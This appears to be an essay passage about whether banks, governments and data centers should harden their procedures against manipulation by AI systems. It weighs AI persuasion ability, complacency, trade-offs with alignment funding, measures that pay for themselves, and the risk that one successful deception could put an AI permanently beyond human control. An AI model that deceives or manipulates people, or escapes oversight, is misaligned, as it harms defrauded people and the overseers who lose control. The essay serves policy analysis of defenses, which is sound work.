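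Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI's later victories over elite debaters and professional canvassers don't refute this prediction. They had already objected that people often give to charity willingly, so getting someone to make a small donation is weak evidence about getting them to do something dangerous. They also left open how much the comparison should allow for human limits such as patience, and writing speed could count as another.

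Even if the prediction is correct, it is less reassuring than it sounds, because fraudsters rarely ask people to act against what they believe is their interest, as the Arup case illustrates. An AI system could be no better than a human at persuading people to do something obviously against their interests, yet much better at making a harmful request look routine.

So the evidence places late-2026 systems between the first range and the second for manipulating people, and well into the second for fast written persuasion. No public evidence places them in the third. They are already dangerous in other ways, as the technical attack on Hugging Face shows. Barak describes their misalignment as bounded, but this refers to what they try to do, not how much damage they could cause. An institution that strengthens its procedures now is therefore preparing for systems it could plausibly face soon,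 and its procedures have a reasonable chance of working against them.

### Complacency and competing uses of money

Hardening might make AI developers careless, and it might do the same to banks and governments. A bank whose fraud losses fall might trust its AI agents with more accounts. If it halves the amount an agent can move from each account but triples the number of accounts the agent manages, the most the bank could lose through that agent rises by half.

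Governments could make a similar mistake by treating resilience as a reason to leave AI companies alone. Kapoor and Narayanan use resilience to argue against strong restrictions on AI because they consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. Anyone who thinks it likely will find their conclusion dangerous. But people can support resilience without agreeing with Kapoor and Narayanan about misalignment. Buterin supports it and also wants slower progress toward superintelligence, more openness from AI companies and continued work on alignment.

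Another objection is that money spent on hardening could have paid for alignment research. This objection is weak for most fraud prevention, since a bank that cut its callback team wouldn't give the savings to alignment researchers. It is stronger for charities and government programs that fund AI safety, because they do choose between the two. It is strongest for people who can do both kinds of work, such as experts in testing AI systems for deception, because more money can't quickly produce more of them.

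Großmann argues that technical work should complement social measures because AI systems that are individually well aligned can still cause harm together. This is a good reason to spend some money on institutions, but it doesn't show that the next million dollars should go to them, particularly if the greatest danger is a far more capable AI system that hardening probably couldn't stop.

A safety charity can avoid much of this conflict by paying only for what banks won't. It might fund signed shutdown orders for data centers, or red-team tests that use misaligned models. It has little reason to buy phishing training for a bank.

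### Measures that pay for themselves

Some hardening is worth doing even if no AI ever pursues a goal of its own. Suppose a company confirms 500 changes to suppliers' account numbers by phone each year, and each call takes ten minutes of a clerk's time at $40 an hour. The calls cost about $3,300 a year. If they prevent one theft of $50,000 every ten years, they prevent an average of $5,000 a year in losses. Any protection against a misaligned AI then comes at no extra cost, so the company can justify the calls without resolving the disagreement about superintelligence.

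Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument for what they call "no regret" policies, which help however AI turns out. These include early warning systems, whistleblower protections and incident-reporting requirements. Jackson (2026) adds an economic reason in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. Countries that suffer less from AI accidents and misuse keep more of AI's benefits, and a small advantage can add up.

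Suppose AI brings a country $100 billion a year in benefits but causes $98 billion in damage, leaving $2 billion. A second country with the same benefits has 5% less damage, or about $93 billion, and keeps almost $7 billion. Even if the second country started using AI five years later, its total gain would overtake the first country's about two years after that. The effect is this large because the damage in the example almost equals the benefits. If the damage were $10 billion, the same 5% reduction would add only $0.5 billion to a net benefit of $90 billion.

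This case has several limits. Some measures don't clearly save more than they cost. The British reimbursement rule, for instance, may barely break even if much of the fraud moved elsewhere, and a measure that only moves fraud does little to protect society from either criminals or misaligned AI.

The savings from preventing fraud also give a data center little reason to practice responding to forged orders. Even at a bank, they justify defenses only until another dollar spent prevents less than a dollar of theft. Measures that pay for themselves this way avoid the dispute over whether misaligned AI is a serious enough risk to spend money on, but anyone who wants stronger checks has to argue that it is.

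To keep up with a capable manipulator, Buterin's loyal assistants would need to run on AI close to the best available, and many people would need to have them. Narayanan and Kapoor list wide access to AI for defense separately from the no-regret policies, because it might make a superintelligence harder to control. They still cautiously recommend it and want governments to be ready to change course. A simple scam filter on a phone carries little of this risk but offers little protection against a system as persuasive as the best con artist.

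The money a measure saves by preventing fraud can justify adopting it, but those savings are no reason to expect it to stop a far more capable AI system. Jackson deliberately considers futures short of human extinction, in which a country can suffer damage, recover and do better next time. A bank can also learn from repeated losses which checks to improve. But if one successful deception could put an AI system permanently beyond human control, there would be no later losses to learn from.
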